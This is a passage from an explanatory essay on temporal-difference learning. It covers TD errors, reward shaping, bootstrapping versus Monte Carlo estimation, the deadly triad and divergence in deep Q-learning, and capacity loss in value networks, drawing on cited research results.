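| TD(λ), λ = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The discount rate $\gamma$ also affects how quickly values are learned. *Decomposing the Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, 2021) analyzes a learner that knows the environment exactly and updates every state at once, in a task that never ends. In the worst case, each sweep over the states multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$. Halving the error then takes 7 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ but 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$, because the values depend on rewards much further away. Bootstrapping over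 ten steps multiplies the error by $\gamma^{10}$ per sweep, so halving it at $\gamma = 0.99$ takes only 7 sweeps. The corridor is easier than this worst case, since five sweeps give the exact values for "always right". For long horizons, Romoff proposes learning values for short horizons first and using them as a training signal for the longer ones.

### Training a policy on TD errors

So far the agent has only predicted. Romoff distinguishes two ways to turn the predictions into better behaviour. In value-based methods, the agent chooses actions directly by their estimated values. In actor-critic methods, it keeps a separate policy, the *actor*, and uses the value function, the *critic*, to train it. A simple actor-critic method changes the policy after every step by

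$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy and $\beta$ is another step size. The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. After a positive TD error the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action, and after a negative one less likely.

The policy gradient that Thinking Machines analysed multiplies the direction for the whole rollout by one number, so useless steps share in the credit for a success. Here each action gets a number of its own. Take the coin-tossing agent again, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a critic that has already learned the correct values:

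| TD error for a step | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the right | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| To the left | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.30 |

Every step to the left now gets a negative signal immediately, even on a run that ends in success. The agent no longer has to average over many runs to learn that those steps didn't help. The signal is weak near the start, though, because being in room 1 rather than room 2 makes little difference to an agent that will keep choosing its moves by coin toss.

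Barto told Communications of the ACM that he and Sutton took this idea from the theory of animal learning, in which "predictors of reward act as reward themselves". Researchers who knew the algorithm later recognised it in Wolfram Schultz's experiments on the brain chemical dopamine. Sutton considers this perhaps the greatest exchange yet between engineering and brain science.

Sutton gave Patel the example of a chess player who wants to win the game but would like to learn from shorter-term events, such as taking a piece. If taking the piece raises the predicted chance of winning, the increase immediately reinforces the move that led to it. This differs from the fixed reward for captures that he and Barto warn against in their textbook, which would be the same for a good capture and a disastrous one. The TD error depends on the resulting position, so with a good critic it is positive for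 a capture that helps and negative for one that loses the game. It can also be positive for giving a piece away. Sutton told Patel he was impressed that AlphaZero would sacrifice pieces for a better position and wait patiently for the benefit, which an agent rewarded for each capture would have little reason to do.

His ten-year start-up example works the same way. Suppose the payout is a billion dollars, and signing a large customer raises the founder's chance of getting it from 1% to 2%. If we ignore discounting, the predicted payout rises by $10 million that day, even though no money has come in.

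The example explains well how a value function supplies feedback once someone has one, but it is less convincing as an account of how the founder learned one from a reward that comes every ten years. If a company passes through five stages, like the rooms of the corridor, and the founder starts with no idea what any of them is worth, TD(0) would give the first stage no value until four companies had succeeded and a fifth had got past that stage, which would take more than forty years. Real founders instead start with estimates formed from other companies, other people's stories and smaller projects of their own.

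### Values as a shaping reward

Designers have long tried to help agents by adding rewards for progress, a practice known as *reward shaping*, but it often goes wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recalls an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and rode in circles to collect its shaping reward. Similarly, if the agent in the corridor gets a bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left, it can collect unlimited reward, without discounting, by walking back and forth between rooms 3 and 4.

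Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The agent gains by moving to a state with higher potential and pays when it moves back. If the potential after the exit is 0, the discounted bonuses over a whole run add up to $-\Phi$ of the starting state, whichever route the agent took. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only form of bonus that guarantees this without further knowledge of the environment, and traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of other forms.

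Now let the potential be the agent's own value function, $\Phi = V$. The shaped reward for a step is then

$$R_{t+1} + F(S_t, S_{t+1}) = R_{t+1} + \gamma\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)$$

$$= R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t) = \delta_t$$

which is exactly the TD error. This is the precise sense in which a value function turns a sparse reward into a dense one: an agent that learns from TD errors is learning from a shaped reward, with its own predictions as the potential.

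*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) explains how this affects delayed rewards. If $V$ is the true value function of the current policy, the expected TD error for an action equals its advantage, and the TD errors on all later steps average zero given that action. The action's whole effect on the expected return therefore appears in the next TD error, leaving no delayed credit to assign. In this ideal case, the corridor's single reward becomes the table of pluses and minuses above. But an agent with the true values has already solved the prediction problem, and those values are out of date as soon as its policy improves.

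The same algebra shows that shaping a TD learner's reward is equivalent to giving it a different starting point. Suppose one learner receives the plain reward and holds estimates $V$, while a second receives the shaped reward and holds estimates $W = V - \Phi$. The second learner's TD error is

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t) + \gamma W(S_{t+1}) - W(S_t) = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

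so the two make identical updates, given the same experience, and stay exactly $\Phi$ apart. A designer who has a good hint about which states are promising can therefore simply start the value estimates there, as Sutton and Barto advise.

### When the prediction is wrong

Apart from the reward, the TD error is computed from the agent's own estimates, so mistakes in those estimates spread backward just as rewards do. Suppose the estimate for room 2 happens to be 1 and all the others are 0, with a step size of 0.5 and no discounting. An agent that steps left from room 3 into room 2 gets a TD error of +1, as large as the one for finding the exit, and learns to go the wrong way. If it then walks back and forth between the two rooms, both estimates settle at about 0.67 and the TD errors shrink to zero, even though the agent never earns a reward.

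Small TD errors therefore show only that the predictions agree with one another. Discounting helps because it pulls each estimate towards $\gamma$ times the other, so both shrink. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they halve about every ten round trips. Leaving through the exit would correct them more directly, but the agent may never get there.

An inaccurate critic can also assign blame to the wrong move. Suppose a chess player captures a piece that was left as bait, and the critic's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The estimate doesn't reflect the trap until a move later, when it drops to 0.2. With one-step TD errors, the capture gets +0.2 and the next move gets −0.5, even though the capture was the mistake. After enough lost games, the estimate for the position after the capture falls to 0.2, and from then on the capture gets −0.3.

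Actor-critic methods can reduce this problem by judging each action on several TD errors instead of one:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

This is generalized advantage estimation, from the 2015 paper that explained TD errors as shaped rewards. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the one-step TD error, while at $\lambda = 1$ the terms for a complete run add up to the actual return minus $V(S_t)$. At values in between, an inaccurate critic can bias the result.

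For the baited capture, without discounting, the first two terms give $0.2 - 0.5\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the player learns to take the bait. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the two terms give the capture a signal of −0.25, which is roughly right even though the critic missed the trap. At $\lambda = 1$ all the critic's later estimates cancel out, so its mistake about the bait does no harm, but any blunder the player makes forty moves later also lowers the capture's signal.

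## When bootstrapping saves experience and when it wastes it

How far an agent should rely on its critic depends on what the critic's estimates add to the outcome of the current run. They can add the outcomes of other runs that passed through the same states, as an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook shows, but they can't add reward that the agent never received.

### Eight runs through two states

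An observer records eight runs of an unknown process with two states, A and B. One run starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end after one step, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The observer wants to estimate the value of each state, without discounting.

Six of the eight visits to B earned a reward of 1, so any sensible method gives B a value of 3/4. For A, a Monte Carlo learner averages the returns that followed visits to A. There was only one, and it was 0, so the answer is 0. Batch TD, which repeats its updates over the same eight runs until the estimates stop changing, gives 3/4. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, write the condition for stopping as

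$$\hat V(s) = \text{average of } \big[R + \hat V(S')\big] \text{ over all recorded steps out of } s$$

where $R$ is the reward for the step and $S'$ is the state it led to. The only recorded step out of A earned 0 and led to B, so $\hat V(A) = 0 + \hat V(B) = 3/4$.

The Monte Carlo answer fits the recorded returns perfectly, while the TD answer is the correct value in the Markov model that best fits the data. In a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the current state. The best-fitting model uses the observed frequencies, so A always leads to B, and B gives a reward of 1 three times in four. If the process really is Markov, a run that reaches B from A has the same expected reward there as any other run, so 3/4 is the better prediction.

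If the state omits relevant information, TD estimates can stay wrong however much data is collected. Suppose B is a room with a locked exit. Agents that start in B have the key, but agents that come from A do not, and the state records only the room. The true value of A is then 0, which matches the Monte Carlo estimate. TD estimates the value of B by averaging over agents with and without the key, then uses that average as its estimate for A. If one run in eight still starts in A as more data is collected, the TD estimate for A will stay near 3/4.

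### Where runs meet

Cheikhi and Russo quantify the gain from bootstrapping when the Markov assumption holds. They give the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. Suppose 1,000 visitors see each version, 5% of them click through to the checkout, and 10% of those buy something. A Monte Carlo learner counts the sales from each version, which average about 5 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so its estimate is typically off by about 45%. TD multiplies each version's click rate by the checkout's sale rate, which it estimates from all 5,000 people who reached the checkout. Its typical error is about 14%, and the Monte Carlo learner would need nearly ten times as many visitors to match it.

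Their theorem covers any process with a finite number of Markov states. For two states $s$ and $s'$, let $C(s, s')$ be the share of all visits to $s'$ that come after a visit to $s$. As the number of recorded runs grows,

$$\frac{\text{mean squared error of TD at } s}{\text{mean squared error of Monte Carlo at } s} \;\to\; C(s)$$

where $C(s)$ is an average of $C(s, s')$ over $s$ itself and the states that can follow it. States get more weight if runs from $s$ visit them often and if chance has a large effect on what happens there. In the two-state example, if A continues to supply one run in eight, the ratio is 1/8, because TD can use all the runs through B and Monte Carlo uses only those that came from A. Each version of the web page supplies only a hundredth of the visits to the checkout, but the gain there is about ten and not a hundred, because TD still has to learn each version's click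 rate from that version's own visitors.

TD may also have no advantage over Monte Carlo. Suppose every run starts in the same state and there is no discounting. The TD errors on a run add up to the return minus the estimate for the starting state. Batch TD makes the errors average zero at every state, so over all the runs they add up to zero, and the estimate for the starting state must equal the average return, which is also the Monte Carlo estimate. An agent that always starts in room 1 of the corridor therefore can't use bootstrapping to improve its estimate of how many steps it will take to leave.

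An agent choosing between actions mainly needs to know the difference between their values, and bootstrapping can help much more with estimating that difference. Suppose two actions lead to the same state two steps later, and a hundred steps of chance events follow. A Monte Carlo learner compares two averages that each contain the noise from a hundred steps. TD uses the same estimate of the shared state's value for both actions, so any error in that estimate cancels when the agent subtracts one action's value from the other's. Cheikhi and Russo prove that TD's squared error in such a comparison is at most proportional to the *crossing time*, the expected number of steps before runs from the two starting points have a state in common. The Monte Carlo error grows with the length of the whole run.

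They checked this on a simulated process with 120 steps and five possible states at each step. With 2,000 recorded runs, TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the value of a starting state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two starting states. In a second simulation, they kept runs from different starting states apart for a set number of steps. TD's advantage shrank as they increased that number and disappeared when the runs met only at the end.

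Leaving the key out of the state biases TD, but including too much keeps different runs from reaching the same states. If the shop's state included which version of the page each visitor had come from, the checkout page would become 100 separate states, and TD would do no better than Monte Carlo. This problem is extreme for an agent that treats its whole history as its state, as Silver and colleagues allow, and for a language model whose state is all the text so far.

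A neural network may still share evidence between similar histories, but the theorem doesn't cover this. It assumes a separate estimate for every state, a fixed policy and plenty of data. Cheikhi and Russo note that when learners must approximate values, the main guarantee for TD allows a larger final error than Monte Carlo's.

### Using the same experience again

Batch TD can reuse all the recorded runs, but the TD(0) learner in the corridor used each step once and then discarded it, so it needed nine runs to bring its estimate for room 1 to 0.5. *Experience replay* stores steps and samples them again for more updates. An agent that walked through the corridor once and replayed that run nine times would get the same estimates from 5 steps of experience instead of 45. With more replays, all five estimates would approach the correct value of 1.

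Replay uses extra memory and computation to learn more from the observations the agent already has. In the corridor, the first run contained everything needed to value all five rooms, so TD(0) was slow mostly because it discarded each transition after one update.

To make full use of replay, an agent has to learn from actions that older versions of its policy took. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) explains that on-policy methods can use only fresh data from the current policy, whereas off-policy methods can also use old data. Bootstrapping makes it easier to learn from old data. An action's reward and next state do not depend on the policy, so a record of a single step remains valid when the policy changes. A full return does depend on the policy, because it includes the results of the older policy's later choices.

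Q-learning, the best-known off-policy TD method, estimates a value for every action in every state, called a Q-value. Its target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the highest Q-value in the next state, whichever action the agent actually took there. This allows Q-learning to combine parts of different runs. Suppose one run goes from room X to room M, takes a wrong turn and earns 0, while another goes from room Y to room M, finds the exit and earns 1. Monte Carlo estimates the value of moving from X to M as 0, the only return that followed that move. Without discounting, Q-learning estimates it as 1, because the second run reached the exit from M, even though no run went from X to the exit.

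Combining replay, bootstrapping and a neural network can make the estimates grow without limit, which is a separate problem from the ones below.

### Long delays

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that TD's first updates are small when the reward comes late. If all the estimates start at 0 and the only reward comes at the end, the first update to an action $i$ steps before the last one is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The agent cannot make this update until $i$ runs after it first gets the reward, because each run moves the reward back only one step. In the corridor, room 1 is four steps before the last room, so its first update was $0.5^5$, or 0.03125. Twenty steps before the end, the first update would be less than a two-millionth of the reward.

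Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the delay. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it gives only the size of the first update, and later ones are larger. In the fifty-room corridor, TD(0) needs 99 runs to bring room 1's estimate to 0.5, which is slow but far from exponential. They accept that a fixed path is an easier case and make their claim about agents whose paths vary at random. The claim is more plausible there, because an agent that rarely returns to a state has few chances to pass the reward back through it. Even so, the theorem limits only how much an agent learns per update, and an agent with replay can make many updates per run.

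RUDDER instead trains a neural network with a memory to predict the final return at every step from the run so far. The agent's reward for each step is the change in this prediction. If runs end in either success or failure, each action earns the amount by which it changed the predicted chance of success. This resembles a TD error, but the network learns from the actual returns of complete runs, so information about the reward doesn't have to travel back state by state. Because the network has a memory, it can also credit the step on which the agent picked up a key.

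Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a 15-by-15 grid, and only the first two matter. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other start gives 50 immediately and nothing more. The agent therefore has to connect the final reward to its first two moves and pass up a reward that arrives sooner. The researchers measured how many runs each method took to reach 90% of the best possible average return, with 100 trials for each delay. RUDDER was faster than TD methods with λ = 0.9 and several forms of reward shaping, and its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay.

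Results on Atari games were less impressive. The researchers added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, and trained on 200 million frames per game. Final scores were higher than with PPO alone on 29 of 52 games. They report considerable gains on four games they chose for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steer the ball. They also warn that the extra network takes time to train, works less well on very long runs and may create spurious rewards.

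Later methods divide the return more simply. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that gives every step an equal share and another that learns a reward for each step so that the rewards sum to the return.

### Bootstrapped targets against actual returns

The general claim that TD learns faster than Monte Carlo is also in doubt when neural networks are used. *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) compared the two in a maze built with the video game Doom. The agent sees the maze in first person, its health declines steadily, and it earns +1 for each health kit it collects. A run lasts up to 525 steps, about a minute of game time.

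Their Monte Carlo agent learned to predict the sum of actual rewards over the next 32 steps and never bootstrapped. They compared it with versions of Q-learning that added up 5 or 20 actual rewards before bootstrapping, and with an actor-critic method. They trained three agents per setting, each for 60 million steps.

Among the Q-learning agents, bootstrapping after 20 steps worked best, and much shorter or longer intervals did worse. Delaying the effect of picking up a kit by two steps reduced the performance of the Monte Carlo and 20-step agents by 8–12% and that of the 5-step agents by 30–40%. With a delay of eight steps, the 5-step agents could hardly survive to the end of a run, while the others lost 30–70% of their performance. Every agent failed at 32 steps, but the Monte Carlo agent coped best with delay overall.

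The Monte Carlo agent also did well when rewards were rare. With only two kits in the maze, an agent moving at random found one every 6,440 steps on average. Even a human player took about 44 steps between kits, and the Monte Carlo agent could predict only 32 steps ahead. It still matched the 20-step Q-learning agent and clearly beat the actor-critic agents.

The result changed when collecting a kit ended the run:

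| Score when the run ends after | 1 kit | 2 kits | 3 kits | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo over 32 steps | 43.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 56.3 |
| Q-learning, 20 steps | 75.9 | 75.5 | 71.8 | 55.3 |
| Q-learning, 5 steps | 74.3 | 71.3 | 67.5 | 48.9 |

Bootstrapping does far better on the one-kit task, which is the closest to a game with a single reward at the end. Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute this to the Monte Carlo agent's limited horizon, since steps taken long before the final reward get no signal from that reward. The table therefore compares bootstrapping with truncated returns, and an agent trained on complete returns might have scored differently.

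They think Monte Carlo did well elsewhere because actual returns are a more reliable signal for a network that is still learning to process images. To test this, they trained networks on a combat task with each method, froze the image layers, and retrained the top two layers from scratch. With image layers from Monte Carlo training, the agents scored 31.8 and 35.2, depending on which method retrained the top layers. With image layers from Q-learning, they scored 18.0 and 19.9. In simple grid worlds, where the agent receives a short description of the positions instead of an image, 5-step Q-learning did best. These results support their explanation and suggest that bootstrapping does the most harm early in training, when the network's predictions are worst.

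### Errors over long horizons

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without acting. They recorded up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual amount of data, for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, including rearranging cubes and walking a humanoid body through a giant maze. They gave the agents exact positions instead of images, so that learning to see could not be the obstacle.

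None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off well below the maximum. All four failed completely on the hardest cube task. A network 35 times larger helped somewhat on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

To find out why, Park and colleagues built an artificial combination lock. It has a row of states, and in each state one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained one Q-learning network to bootstrap after every step and another to bootstrap after 64 steps, on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step network's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Its TD errors were about as small as those of the 64-step network, but its Q-values were much further from the true values, especially in states far from the end.

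As a rough example, suppose the network makes every bootstrapped estimate 0.01 too high. In a lock with 4,096 states, one-step bootstrapping passes estimates back about 4,000 times, so the error at the start reaches about 41. Bootstrapping every 64 steps passes them back only 64 times, so the error is 0.64. In the first state, the wrong action adds only one step, so an error of 41 can easily hide which action is right unless the error is nearly the same for both actions.

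This is consistent with Cheikhi and Russo's finding that TD can shorten the effective horizon. In their setting, errors come from limited data, and the error in a shared state's estimate cancels when the agent compares actions. A neural network can introduce a new error each time it passes an estimate back, and those errors may not cancel.

On the robot tasks, bootstrapping over several steps often improved both final performance and the benefit from extra data, without changing the size of the network. On the hardest cube task, however, scoring above zero was difficult without also dividing the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that reaches them. Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, both divides the policy this way and bootstraps over longer intervals. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master them all.

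Longer intervals also lose some of the benefit of bootstrapping. In the example of rooms X, Y and M, a learner that adds up two actual rewards before bootstrapping would include the wrong turn in its value for the move from X and miss the successful route. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this danger is general, and describes three ways shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy from the data. Park and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, since their method assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

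*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues) tries to avoid this trade-off in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. If the agent can get from a starting state to a waypoint in 8 steps, and from the waypoint to the goal in another 8, it can reach the goal in at most 16. The method learns long distances by joining two shorter ones in this way, which can double the distance covered with each round of bootstrapping. In the best case, a route of 4,096 steps would need only 12 rounds, compared with about 4,000 for one-step TD, so errors have far fewer chances to build up. The method can still join parts of different runs. The paper reports better results than earlier offline methods on difficult long-horizon benchmarks. However, the method depends on adding distances together, and there is no obvious equivalent for a game like chess, where an opponent can stop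 the agent from reaching the waypoint.

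## What happens when the value function is a neural network

A table of values works in the five-room corridor because the agent keeps returning to the same rooms. In a large world, almost no state recurs. Silver and colleagues give the example of a fruit-eating animal that may get injured, face a drought, or come across a new tree every day. A table would hold no estimate for a new tree, however many others the animal had tried.

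Even a small task can have too many states for a table to be practical. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues had an agent collect five fruits placed at random among ten spots on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent's position and the uneaten fruits form more than 60,000 possible states, and an agent using a table has to learn about each one separately. The video game Ms. Pac-Man has over 150 objects. If each is either there or eaten, that already makes about $10^{45}$ combinations.

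Function approximation avoids this by computing a state's value from its features. Suppose the agent in the fifty-room corridor stores a single number $w$, starting at 0, and values room $n$ at $w \times n/50$. With a step size of 0.5 and no discounting, the first exit has a TD error of 1 and raises $w$ to 0.5. Room 50 is now valued at 0.5, room 25 at 0.25 and room 1 at 0.01. On the next run, every step to the right has a positive TD error. With a table, TD(0) would need fifty runs to change room 1's estimate.

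The extra speed comes from assuming that rooms with higher numbers are better, which happens to be true here. If room 49 contained a pit, the agent would still rate that room above every other except the last, and no amount of experience would help, because a single number can't represent the pit.

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and learns its own features. This is probably what Silver and colleagues mean when they write that value functions "drive learning of deeper associations". A chess network might first learn that positions with a trapped king are usually won. Bootstrapping then gives high targets to the positions that lead there, and the network can learn features those positions share, such as missing pawns in front of the king. One win can therefore change the estimates for a vast number of positions the agent has never seen.

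### Two states that share a weight

Sharing weights also means that updating the value of one state can change the estimate the agent uses as its target. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*, because together they can make value estimates grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains how, using an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) with two states and one weight, $w$. The first state has an estimated value of $w$ and always leads to the second, which has an estimated value of $2w$. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of $w$ is 0.

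Suppose the agent updates only the first state, as it might when it learns from old data in which that state is common. The TD update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(\gamma \cdot 2w - w)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a step size of 0.1, each update makes $w$ 8% larger:

| Updates | First state | Second state | Target for first state | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.94 | 0.86 |
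| 10 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 3.89 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 3,960 | 1,760 |

Each update moves the first state's estimate towards its target, but the target moves 1.8 times as far in the same direction because both depend on the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a network in this position as "chasing its own tail".

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth in this example. With a table, the second state's estimate would stay at 2 and the first would settle at 1.8, which is wrong but finite. With Monte Carlo targets, the agent would learn from the actual return, and $w$ would shrink to 0. With on-policy learning, the agent would also update the second state every time it visited it. If it visited that state ten times in a row before the run ended, each of those updates would lower $w$, and one run would take it from 1 to about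 0.45. In other cases, however, two of the three ingredients can be enough to cause instability, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

Without any one of these three ingredients, the agent also needs more experience to learn. Off-policy learning lets it reuse old data, bootstrapping combines evidence from runs that reach the same state, and function approximation extends that evidence to new states. All three help most when rewards are rare.

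The usual remedy is a *target network*, a periodically refreshed copy of the value network that the agent uses only to compute targets. In the example, a copy frozen at $w = 1$ holds the target at 1.8, so the estimate rises to 1.8 and stops. When the agent refreshes the copy, the target jumps to 3.24. The estimate can still grow by 80% between refreshes, so the target network slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

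### How often deep networks diverge

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to know why deep Q-learning works at all, given this example. They studied variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind agent that learned to play many Atari games from the screen image using all three ingredients. They ran each of 336 settings three times on each of 57 games, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so all true values had to lie between −100 and 100. They used the term *soft divergence* for estimates outside that range.

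No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which bootstraps from the same network that it is updating. The rate depended heavily on the settings:

| Setting, with plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 1 step | 94% |
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps | 21% |
| Small networks | 53% |
| Larger networks | 67% |
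| Replay that samples all steps equally | 52% |
| Replay that most strongly favours surprising steps | 77% |

Target networks helped a great deal, as did correcting a separate problem. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it takes the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two is then 1 in three cases out of four, and averages 0.5. *Double Q-learning* reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another. Correcting the bias without using a target network for the values cut soft divergence from 61% to 33%. Standard double Q-learning, which does both, cut it to about 10%, although the rate was 23% when replay strongly favoured surprising steps.

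Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw the same pattern in the two-state example when they added a second weight, so a network's many weights may help it recover. But recovery takes time, and runs with soft divergence tended to score worse. Some agents with values around 1,000 still played fairly well, which suggests their networks had ranked the actions roughly correctly. Larger networks produced more impossible values but also the best scores.

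There may be other ways to keep Q-learning stable. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) used a linear approximation to analyse when updates can diverge. They also designed a method for continuous control that did well without target networks.

Divergence still limits how much an agent can learn from each step of experience. An agent can learn more by making several updates per step, and Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tested how critics fail when there are too many updates. They deliberately used very wide networks without the usual stabilisers. On a simulated walking task with four updates per step, the critic's error exploded within 80,000 steps in 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds. Smaller networks of standard size stayed stable on the same task for 40,000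 steps with sixteen updates per step. *Layer normalisation*, which keeps each layer's outputs within a standard range, prevented explosions in all 32 runs that used it, while 17 of 32 matching runs without it exploded. It also lowered the median return, so stability alone did not improve learning.

### Learning to predict zero

A long stretch without reward can damage a network even if its estimates stay small. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) calls this *capacity loss*, meaning that a network trained on one set of targets after another becomes slower to fit new ones.

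The last layer of a value network computes the value as a weighted sum of features. If all the targets are zero, the network can fit them perfectly by shrinking every feature towards zero or giving every state the same features. In the corridor, a network that did this would no longer distinguish room 1 from room 5. When the agent found the exit, the update would raise the values of all five rooms equally, so the agent could not use them to tell which way to go.

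Lyle and colleagues first tested for capacity loss, a decline in a network's ability to fit new targets, outside reinforcement learning. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with targets produced by a random network, and changed the targets 30 times. Smaller networks got worse at fitting each new set in the time allowed, but networks with about a million weights got better, so capacity loss isn't inevitable. The researchers then took networks from various stages of training on Atari games and trained them to fit new random targets. In most games, networks from later stages did modestly worse.

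A network's *feature rank* measures whether it can still tell states apart. It is the number of independent directions in which the network's features vary across 5,000 states, ignoring very small variations. The rank was much lower in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, than in Pong, where they are frequent. In some agents on sparse-reward games, it collapsed almost completely. This happened to one agent on a sparse version of Pong, which began to improve only after its rank recovered. A high rank did not guarantee progress, since an agent can fail for many other reasons.

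Their remedy, *Initial Feature Regularization* (InFeR), adds ten extra outputs to the network, which start with random values for each state. As the network learns to predict reward, the agent also trains it to reproduce scaled-up versions of those initial values. The network must therefore keep features that distinguish states.

On Montezuma's Revenge, a double Q-learning agent that explored only by occasional random actions earned no reward throughout training. With InFeR, it overtook Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, even though Rainbow is a stronger agent with a better exploration method. InFeR also improved Rainbow on this game and gave it a net gain across 57 Atari games, mostly on games where Rainbow had played far below human level. InFeR slowed learning on some other games, including Asteroids, but wider networks reduced or removed much of that slowdown.

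*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis that develops the same work, notes that InFeR's extra targets contain no new information about the environment. The agent's failure on Montezuma's Revenge therefore can't be due only to a shortage of information in the reward. It probably found rewards occasionally but couldn't learn from them, although InFeR may also have changed how it explored.

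Later researchers usually call the problem *plasticity loss* and disagree about its cause. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause is unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to identify two causal mechanisms and proposes changing how much weight the agent gives each stored sample. A common remedy is to periodically reset part or all of the network and retrain it from stored experience.

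A critic can keep learning after its features collapse. Bu and colleagues found that critics for a simulated running robot kept improving with more than three quarters of their units dormant, though periodic resets improved them further. That robot earns reward for its speed on every step, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the targets stay at zero. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, unstable TD learning caused more of the failures than gradual plasticity loss, so an agent can need protection from both.

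### Targets that do not come from the reward

InFeR's targets are random, but an agent can also train its features on targets that tell it something about the world. DeepMind's UNREAL agent, from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), combines an actor-critic method with three *auxiliary tasks*, extra things to learn that help to train the shared network. *DARLA* (2017) summarises them:

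- In *pixel control*, the agent learns additional policies that change the pixels in different parts of the image as much as possible. This needs no reward from the environment, and it favours features that show what the agent can affect.
- In *reward prediction*, the agent sees three consecutive observations from its stored experience and predicts the reward on the next step. It samples moments near a reward more often, so that the zeros don't swamp the rare rewards.
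- In *value replay*, the agent trains its value function again on stored experience.

UNREAL minimises one combined error,

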